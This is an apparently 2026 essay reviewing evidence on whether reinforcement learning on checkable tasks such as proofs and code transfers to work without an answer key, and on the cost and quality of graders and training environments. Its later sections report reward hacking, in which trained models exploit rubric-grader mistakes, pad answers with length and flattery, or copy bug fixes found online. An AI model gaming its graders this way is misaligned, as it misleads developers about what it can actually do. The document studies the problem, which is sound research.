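Critics of the excitement do not generally deny that AI can prove important theorems. In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that proof is only one stage in a long process of automation. Calculators and computers had already taken over arithmetic, and software such as Mathematica much of the manipulation of formulas. He places asking the right questions and opening new fields above proof.

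Ord points out that a machine could not find good questions by trying every possible one. If a line of mathematics has 80 symbols, with 30 choices for each, there are about 10¹¹⁸ possible lines. A machine that settled each in a microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Human mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions while generating very few of the dull ones.

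Ord's examples of new fields show that the obstacle is sometimes thinking of an idea rather than proving it. He thinks somebody could have explained the key ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. No benchmark measures this skill well, so developers also lack a good verifiable reward for training it. Ord says there is very little evidence either way about whether AI can ask powerful questions, and that it may learn to do so very soon.

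The Navier–Stokes, Unique Games and Riemann results all came after Ord's essay, but his main point still holds, because people posed all three questions, in Riemann's case 167 years earlier, and chose to set AI to work on them. However, Ord also mentions discovering powerful new methods as important work beyond ordinary proof, and Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games construction suggests that AI has begun to do some of that.

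Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected on different grounds in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement of September 11, 2026. The signatories, who include Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they say that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Harris (2026) had made a similar complaint in June in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, after helping to write a declaration on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed.

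The Riemann proof soon provided an extreme example. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet have an explanation they could teach. A verifier such as Lean rewards illuminating and incomprehensible proofs equally, so training on that reward alone does not encourage a model to produce proofs people can understand. People may still extract the ideas later, perhaps with AI's help.

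Patel accepts that progress has been greatest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. But he uses Ord's point to argue the other way. If AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields, he reasons, then lacking those abilities restricts it much less than one might have thought. This is a good answer to anyone who expected AI to need deep mathematical taste before it could do anything important, but a weak one to the medallists. Patel largely agrees with them that mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures. He thinks AI companies have the opposite priorities, because they care mainly whether a new training recipe works.

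## Whether gains carry over to tasks that have no automatic check

The forecasters' argument requires either that training a model to produce proofs also makes it better at work that no program can mark, or that AI research be automated. Transfer is improvement on kinds of tasks that a model did not train on. Researchers measure it by training a model on one subject, such as mathematics, and testing it on others.

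The other subjects usually have answer keys too. A program can mark a medical exam question as easily as an equation, even though medicine is far from mathematics. But there is no answer key for advising a patient who has two illnesses and hates taking pills. A model could improve on the exam without giving better advice, and many of the experiments include only the exam.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

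The best-known evidence against transfer comes from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models with their base models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, including law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

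Results varied widely around the averages. One method of training on code raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 30 points on code but lowered them by 23 points in other domains, while it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's scores by 25 points on code and 24 points in other domains. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domain they were trained on. Different teams had trained the models on different data, and a few models were trained on conversation or following instructions instead of mathematics or code, so the averages are a poor guide to the effect of any one kind of training.

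To compare domains more cleanly, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge questions. The copy trained on mathematics also improved at code, but transfer from code to mathematics was weaker and less consistent. Both of these copies got worse at law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions.

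Hu and colleagues' explanation is that mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. A simpler explanation may account for part of the result, namely that a model this small knows little law or medicine and training on mathematics won't teach it any. The result also depended on the starting model. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere. They count this as confirmation, because the gap between the two figures is again about five points. But the Llama model improved slightly in other subjects while the earlier model got slightly worse, so the two results differ on whether practice in one subject damages the others.

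In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results for reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same problems, all in mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and the other learned by imitating a larger model's written solutions.

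| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Health-care questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| "Non-reasoning" tasks, average of four tests | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Imitation taught the model nearly as much mathematics but damaged its other abilities. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts how often a model produces its own attempts, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's wording. After reinforcement learning, the words whose ranking changed most were logical ones such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed the ranking of many words unrelated to the problem. Among more than 20 released models, Huan and colleagues again found that gains carried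 over better to other tasks in those trained by reinforcement learning.

Even so, the gain on health-care questions was under 3 points, compared with 26 in mathematics, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding fairly well. The "non-reasoning" tasks can also be checked automatically. They include answering questions about a passage, judging how long everyday events last, and following instructions that a program can verify. The instruction-following score rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

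### When the marking program misses the answer

Some reported transfer is an artefact of marking. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives the example of a question about a runner's average speed. The base model ended its solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put the letter B in a box, as it had learned to do in training. Both were right, but a marking program that looked only for boxes marked the base model wrong. Across 500 science questions, the measured gain in accuracy from training was 30.6 points with that program, but 9.8 points when Lyu marked the same answers with a program that could read either form.

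Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points under publicly available marking programs but only 4.0 points under the more flexible program. By this measure, 82% of the apparent transfer was a change in where the models wrote their answers. An independent estimate, based on language models reading a sample of the responses, was 77%. In a 32-billion-parameter pair, however, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked.

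Lyu did not re-mark other researchers' results, so the 82% reduction may not apply to Huan and colleagues' gains. But some of the starting scores in this literature are suspiciously low. One base model in Hu and colleagues' study scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose possible answers are yes, no and maybe. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the marking program was probably missing most of the answers. Such errors can exaggerate transfer if training teaches a model to put its answers where the program can detect them, or hide transfer if training has the opposite effect.

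### Answers that need a judge

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not been taught to hold conversations, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions on many subjects, or everyday requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model that never saw the correct answer. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the prompts and the reward together, making it impossible to tell which mattered.

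Yin and colleagues tested conversational ability with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both, a language model judges each answer against one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
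| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Everyday requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training the model on mathematics with a verifier made it much better at conversation, but training it on conversation helped far more. Using more checkable questions did not make up the difference. Another team trained a model from the same base on 46 times as many web questions, and it won only 30.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

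Training on everyday conversation improved mathematics more than the reverse. The conversation-trained model nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH500, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics. The verifier helped most on the hardest problems. On the AIME exams, the mathematics-trained model averaged 14.3% and the conversation-trained one 11.7%, up from 7.7% before training.

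Each run used only about 61,000 attempts, roughly 1% of R1-Zero's total. Since such different kinds of practice improved mathematics by almost the same amount, the model was probably learning to use abilities it already had. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how conversation would change after months of training on problems the base model could hardly ever solve.

The size of the gain in conversation is also uncertain. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge, the mathematics-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, and the conversation-trained model's fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. The conversation-trained model still scored higher, but Gemini did not score the untrained model, so the gain from mathematics training under this second judge is unknown.

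The untrained Qwen model was also easy to improve. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran to the length limit, so any training that taught it to stop after answering would have raised its score. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Training on mathematics raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on everyday requests raised it to 35.1%. Mathematics training also raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 54.9% to 56.7%, a much smaller gain than Qwen's. Llama improved by only about 3 points in mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer. Still, training on mathematics gave Qwen about 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that training on everyday requests did, and gave Llama about 17%.

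Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) found a similar limit in longer training. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, they trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model only on questions with known answers, and another on a mixture of such questions and ordinary conversations scored by a reward model. After 450 steps the two were about equally good at mathematics and science, but the first scored 71.5% on Arena-Hard and the second 84.8%. When the model was trained on conversations alone, its answers began to grow abnormally long after about 50 steps, a sign of reward hacking, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. Mixing in questions with known answers kept the training steadier, so these questions may help with tasks that have no automatic check, even where skill at mathematics doesn't transfer to them directly.

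AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard score answers by how good they look to a judge at the time. A judge can tell whether a list of places to stay is clear and seems sensible, but it can't check the recommendations by staying there. These tests are a reasonable guide to whether a model is a pleasant and competent assistant, but a weak guide to whether a business would do well by following its advice.

### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

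Most of the training tasks that companies now build involve acting over many steps, so transfer between environments may matter more than transfer between written subjects. Small agents don't transfer very well between environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five simulated environments at a time, including an online shop, a household and a grid world. The models improved by 15 to 79 points in the environment they trained in. In the other four, the average change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

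By contrast, skills transferred very well within a single environment. Practice on the easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's success on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. But practice in the grid world cut its overall success at shopping from 28.6% to 10.3%. Much of what these agents learn is apparently specific to one environment.

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta also found, in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), that an 8-billion-parameter agent got worse in unfamiliar environments as it improved in the one where it trained. Having a lot of information to sort through and having to plan further ahead during training seemed to limit the damage. Even adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw improved transfer. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared the agent for a simulated science laboratory better than training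 in a simulated household did, although the household and laboratory tasks are much more alike. If this holds for larger models, developers could make training more useful without closely copying real workplaces.

Larger agents have done better. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, such as work with spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks was software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, meaning it solved about 42 more of the 731 problems. It also improved on four other outside benchmarks, by 2.8 to 9.6 points.

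The model's working habits changed too. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and its average fix shrank from about 416 added lines to 112. On an office task, the base model calculated a shop's conversion rate as more than 100%, apparently without detecting the error. The trained model worked out the order of the customers' actions and divided the right numbers. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) suggests that long tasks in any field teach an agent to keep track of its goal and check whether it has reached it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because the study did not vary the structure of the tasks to test it.

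The gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It needed this step because it rarely solved the office tasks by itself. The researchers also trained only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Both papers come from Surge AI, which supplies training data and has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks are useful.

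In another Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks using reinforcement learning alone, without imitation. The model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks they tried, by 4.7 to 20 points. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 projects that experts estimated could take a person up to 400 hours each, it completed five projects, up from one, although none of its training tasks were as long.

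The base model had usually come close. On one benchmark, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it built nearly everything in a list of 20 requirements but failed because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model placed them correctly. On another task, the trained model had no compressed files for testing a decompression program, so it wrote a compressor to make some. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge about software.

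Checking one's work is useful in almost any job, so this is some of the best evidence for broad transfer. But every task came with a precise specification, and hidden tests decided whether the model had met it. A lawyer drafting a settlement can check that it contains every clause the client asked for, but judging whether those are the right clauses takes a different skill, which nothing in the training rewarded.

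### Why the results differ

The starting model explains much of the difference in how well gains transfer. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues obtained their largest gains from models fresh from pretraining, which had a lot to learn about reasoning at length and giving a clear answer. Those skills help with almost any test, but a model needs to learn them only once. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1, and they found much less transfer. A leading company's model is more like the one Hu and colleagues used, because it has already been through many rounds of training.

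But gains may carry over better in larger models. Small models have few facts to reason with, and training on one task can easily disturb what they have learned about another. The two large agents transferred better than the small ones, though they were also trained on more varied or carefully made tasks. Hu and colleagues found no such benefit from size, but their models had at most 32 billion parameters.

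Whether a model's gains appear to carry over can depend on the test. By Huan and colleagues' own measures, their mathematics-trained model improved at ordinary language tasks. Zeng and colleagues later gave the same model four conversation and writing tests. It scored a respectable 76.9% on Arena-Hard but only 1.2 on WritingBench, where three other 14-billion-parameter models scored between 6.3 and 8.5. One of those three had also trained only on questions with known answers, so such training does not inevitably lead to poor writing. The mathematics-trained model shows successful transfer if common-sense questions count as open-ended tasks, but not if the task is writing a report.

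### Long work without an answer key

The dispute is partly about long tasks that programs can't mark, and none of these experiments includes one. The conversation tests have no answer key, but they require only a short piece of writing, and programs can mark even the longest software projects, which would take a person weeks. No experiment trains a model only on checkable tasks and then measures whether it gets better at work such as running a court case or managing a difficult employee for six months.

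No leading company has published a comparison of its own model before and after training on verifiable tasks, and the dispute over pass@k lacks this evidence too. Results from finished models are hard to interpret because their training combines verifiers with reward models and other graders. The available evidence on these models, from early comparisons of o1 with GPT-4o to Greenblatt's observations on taste and judgement, suggests that gains carry over unevenly.

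Training on checkable tasks seems to improve performance on other tasks too. Training on office work improved software engineering, and a trillion-parameter model became better at projects far longer than any it had practised. It is not yet clear that such training alone produces good judgement about what is worth doing, and the small gains in law and medicine are a reason not to assume it does.

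Normal-technology proponents can fairly say that gains tend to shrink as tasks become less like the training, and that models needed separate training with a different reward to get good at conversation. But this does not establish their conclusion that consequential work must be learned through real-world deployment. Yin and colleagues improved conversation using a public set of prompts and a reward model that other researchers had already built. That reward model drew on human preferences, but the new model did not have to be deployed to customers to improve.

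The forecasters might be right even if practice improves only closely related kinds of work, because a company can add more kinds of practice until most jobs are close to at least one of them. The million or so environments that Lambert describes may be an early attempt at this. It would work only if somebody could write a useful grader for tasks similar to handling a court case or a difficult employee, as Surge AI's experts did for spreadsheets and code.

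## Whether checks and simulated workplaces can be built for consequential work

Writing graders for other kinds of work is now a specialized business. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment start-ups and AI companies for a newsletter published by the research group Epoch AI. They reported that mathematics and code, where the business began, were still the most common subjects, but that office work was growing quickly as a subject.

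A typical product is a copy of familiar software with a set of tasks. In a copy of Excel, the model might have to turn raw sales records into a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference table. In a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial firms use to look up market data, it might have to calculate how fast several companies have grown over five years. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

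### What 100,000 tasks would cost

A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program, can cost about $300,000. Each task usually adds $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

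Suppose a company buys 100,000 tasks that share 100 copies of applications:

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | $20 million | $200 million |
| Building the copies | $2 million | $30 million |
| Computing for training | $240 million | $240 million |
| Total | $262 million | $470 million |

Barber and Denain estimate that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The whole programme would cost between 1.4% and 2.5% of that. But 100,000 tasks spread over the 1,000 jobs in Forethought's example would be only 100 tasks per job. A million tasks would cost $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion including computing, or up to 23% of that budget, which is a lot but possibly affordable.

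These prices are for the tasks people build now. Some complex software tasks already cost $20,000, and harder professional work may also cost more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to teach and grade models. At that rate, $2,000 buys five hours, which is little time to write and check a task based on a long lawsuit.

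Actual spending is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and would spend three to five times as much in 2026. Wing VC has a financial interest in this market because it was one of the investors that put $40 million into Bespoke Labs, which builds environments (Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

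Sales figures from later in 2026 show strong demand for training data and environments. Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from developers of large models, and pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays these figures from The Information. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments. Halluminate, a nine-person company, sells finance environments to four leading American AI companies. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that Halluminate has annualized sales in the mid-eight figures, or roughly $50 million.

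Chinese companies buy from the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. Like Mercor's revenue, that figure includes other kinds of training data, and nobody has published a separate total for environments. Still, these sums are small compared with what the leading companies spend on computers.

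### Quality control

The people Barber and Denain interviewed had less trouble finding experts than managing them and checking their work. Contractors may quietly have a language model write the tasks. One researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. The difficulty of tasks also needs checking, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it always fails. Buyers often want the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never does, the task may be impossible, and a second expert has to show that it can be done by solving it without seeing the answer.

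The problems can be much worse where buyers check less. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until the people at the end of the chain earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Experts had prepared the first 5% carefully, and the other 95% was padding. AI companies now test whether each supplier's data improves a model, and permanently ban suppliers whose data does not. Some suppliers have responded by hiring their own experts, including Handshake AI, which employs about 800 full time.

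### Substitutes for a strict verifier

Many office tasks produce something that a program cannot compare with a known answer, such as a memo or a piece of advice. For these, developers often use a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, and a grading model decides whether the answer meets it. The reward is then:

reward = (weights of good points present + weights of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

For the patient who has two illnesses and hates taking pills, a rubric might give 5 points for warning that two of the drugs interact, 4 for not telling the patient to stop a drug without asking anyone, 3 for suggesting a way to take fewer pills and 2 for saying when to call a doctor. An answer that does everything except suggest a way to take fewer pills scores (5 + 4 + 2) ÷ 14, or 0.79. Because partial credit separates a fair answer from a poor one, the model can learn even if none of its attempts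 is perfect.

Reward models need no list of criteria, but a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. If a strict check also exists, developers can limit the damage by applying it first. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, ranked each group of attempts by correctness, which still requires an answer key, and used a reward model only to order the correct attempts among themselves and the incorrect ones among themselves. In one example with six attempts, the reward model scored a wrong attempt highest. Ranking by the reward model alone would have given that attempt the highest advantage, +2, but the combined ranking gave it −0.4. On multiple-choice medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2% after this training and 62.7% after ordinary GRPO.

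Another substitute uses a reference answer but no separate grader. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, took the reward from the model's own probabilities:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The training system keeps the reasoning but replaces the answer with the reference answer.
3. It finds the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer, and averages these probabilities.
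4. It subtracts the average that the reference answer would get without the reasoning. The difference is the reward, and a negative difference counts as zero.

Suppose that, after reasoning, the model gives the three tokens of the reference answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is 0.55. If the average was 0.40 without the reasoning, the reward is 0.15. Yu and colleagues average the probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to wording. If the first token's probability fell to 0.01 because the model preferred a synonym, the average would only fall to 0.54, but the product would fall by 80%.

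They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. Its average score on seven tests rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% after training with a rule-based verifier. The method saves effort because nobody has to write rules for every way of phrasing an answer, though somebody still has to supply the answer. The reward also favours reasoning that leads to that answer, a drawback for work such as drafting a settlement, where several very different answers may be equally good.

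*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without reference answers. It sorts the steps of the model's reasoning into kinds, maps which kinds follow which, and rewards maps with tight clusters and short routes between them. Training a 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics raised its average score from 64.5% to 72.2%, slightly above the 71.7% it reached when rewarded for correct answers. The model also improved at open-ended requests when trained on those. Because this reward cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, the most likely explanation is that the small model had abilities it was not using. The result is therefore weak evidence that such a reward could teach a model a profession.

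### How a model fooled its graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, tested how reliable rubrics remain during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies judged the answers separately, and its judgments were not used in training. On answers from before the training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

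Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit, and calculated what share of that credit all three panel members rejected:

| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The graders made three kinds of mistake, about equally often. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion asked for several things and the grader accepted an answer with only some of them. For example, a criterion might ask for a drug's dose and its daily maximum, and the grader would pass an answer that gave only the dose. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the answer never stated, or stated without the required explanation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or just the right topic. The strong grader made the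 same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

A better grader did not solve the second problem, which was in the rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

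Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised them for errors or unwanted material. A doctor can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

This was a small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. The panel consists of language models too, though it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Rubrics written by doctors might work better than these, which came from a largely automated collection. But even in HealthBench, a medical test with doctor-written rubrics, 76% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something.

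### Two queries with the same result

Text-to-SQL looks much easier to check than medical advice. The task is to turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language most business databases use. The usual verifier runs the model's query and an expert's reference query on the same database, and gives a reward of 1 if the results match. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model for this task. The researchers, most of them at the University of Illinois, had found serious faults in both the verifier and the reference queries.

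Two queries can return the same result even though they calculate different quantities. Suppose a customer buys a $30 kettle in one order and a $10 mug in another, and the task is to find the average value of an order. The correct query adds up each order and averages the totals, which gives $20. A wrong query that averages the prices of individual items also gives $20, so the verifier rewards it. If the first order had also included a $50 toaster, the correct query would return $45 and the wrong one $30.

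The technical report *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which each of a customer's orders happened to contain one item. To find out how common such errors were, Zhu and Choi used a program that tests whether two queries agree on every possible database up to a limited size. On average, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference query, and the proportion did not fall over 300 steps of training.

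GRPO cannot correct for this. If 6 of 16 attempts earn a reward and 2 of those 6 are wrong, all 6 get an advantage of +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong queries as strongly as the right ones. Zhu and Choi reduced the reward to 0.8 when the program found a difference. The model had also been ignoring some of the background information supplied with questions, so they penalised it for failing to work through that information. In one task, the background information defined a sodium-free recipe as one with no sodium, but the model counted any recipe with less than 5 units.

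The reference answers were even less reliable. Experts examined about 2,500 tasks from BIRD, a widely used training set, and found at least one error in 61% of them. More than half of the reference queries were wrong. One question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query searched for those with more than 10. An AI reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 was usually right when it reported an error, but it found only 24.5% of the errors, so experts had to inspect every task. Other experts then checked the first round of corrections and rejected 16% of them. Some tasks needed up to four rounds of correction and checking.

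When Zhu and Choi trained an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the original tasks, its accuracy fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the test. Training on the corrected tasks instead raised it by 5 to 7 points, although there were only about a quarter as many. The improved reward added another 3 to 4 points. On the harder of the two tests, the final model reached 93.0% by taking the most common result of 16 attempts. The researchers compare this with 92.96% for people, but that figure comes from a different set of questions, so the comparison shows only that the model is close to human accuracy. In most of its remaining failures, the question was ambiguous and the model had chosen a reasonable reading.

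Normal-technology proponents can argue from this case that checks are much harder to build than they look. If most tasks in a popular training set were faulty even though databases give definite answers, tasks about lawsuits or personnel problems are likely to be worse. Forecasters can point out that 2,500 corrected tasks were enough. Even at $2,000 each, they would cost $5 million, and a newer reviewer than o3 might catch more of the errors. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that checking data carefully may now improve results more than building more elaborate systems does.

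The correction worked because an expert could tell whether a query was right by examining it closely. But experienced sales managers might agree that a campaign plan was sensible and still be wrong about whether customers would buy.

### Reward hacking and the forecasters' argument

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment. A model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution online, or find a later version of the program in its files and copy the fix. The tricks are harder to spot when the grader uses a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length.

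Reward hacking complicates the second step of the forecasters' argument, that AI companies can produce enough tasks to train on. The graders have to remain accurate while training rewards the model for finding their mistakes. Testing a grader on ordinary answers can therefore overstate how accurate it will be during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the weak grader wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria before training, but by the end 65% of the credit it newly gave was wrong. The two percentages have different denominators, but the second shows that by then training was mostly rewarding new answers for the grader's mistakes.

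More training compute makes this worse. The model trained with the weak grader improved on HealthBench until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. This is the danger Reed described, that a laboratory will mistake progress on its own tests for progress in the real skill. A forecast that assumes more training always increases capability would be wrong for work with graders this weak.

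However, the researchers noticed the decline without deploying the model. They used stronger models as judges and a test written by doctors, both of which a closed laboratory could have. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when it could see the rubric. This resemblance stopped increasing at about the same point in training as the panel's scores. Developers can use this sign to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't give them a better reward for training further.

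Comparison with a stronger judge is harder for leading companies, because the best model in the world has no stronger model to judge it, while a 7-billion-parameter model has many. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses the same kind of comparison, also cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth. A leading company can still use human experts, tests that run code, and groups of models that check each other's work. Barber and Denain report that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, although it remained a top concern. The problem therefore looks manageable where inspection reveals mistakes, and much less so where they appear only after someone acts on the advice.

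### Where realistic tasks come from

Even an accurate grader is of little use if the task leaves out what makes the real work hard. Experts can supply from memory some of what is missing. A lawyer who writes training tasks draws on what they learned from real clients, including knowledge that no firm wrote down.

The companies that make office software know how people use it and where it fails. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, though the details are not public. Other companies are hostile. Amazon, for example, has sued Perplexity over an AI shopping tool.

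Some developers buy records of real work. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that in China a record of what someone did in an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440, and a record of a complete piece of work for about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500. When the founder of a profitable application asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice, the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data. Such records also bring privacy risks. After a large data leak at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company.

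Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes a test made from anonymised data about real private transactions. Its 88 problems cover due diligence, the investigation a buyer makes before acquiring a company. Finance professionals wrote and reviewed the problems, and programs and AI agents check the results. They are for evaluating models, but a company could build training tasks in the same way.

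These sources depend on deployment to different degrees:

| Source of tasks | Do people have to be using AI for the work? | Does it contain a record of real work? |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles from a generator | No | No |
| Tasks that experts write from experience | No | Only what the experts remember |
| Records of past company acquisitions | No | Yes |
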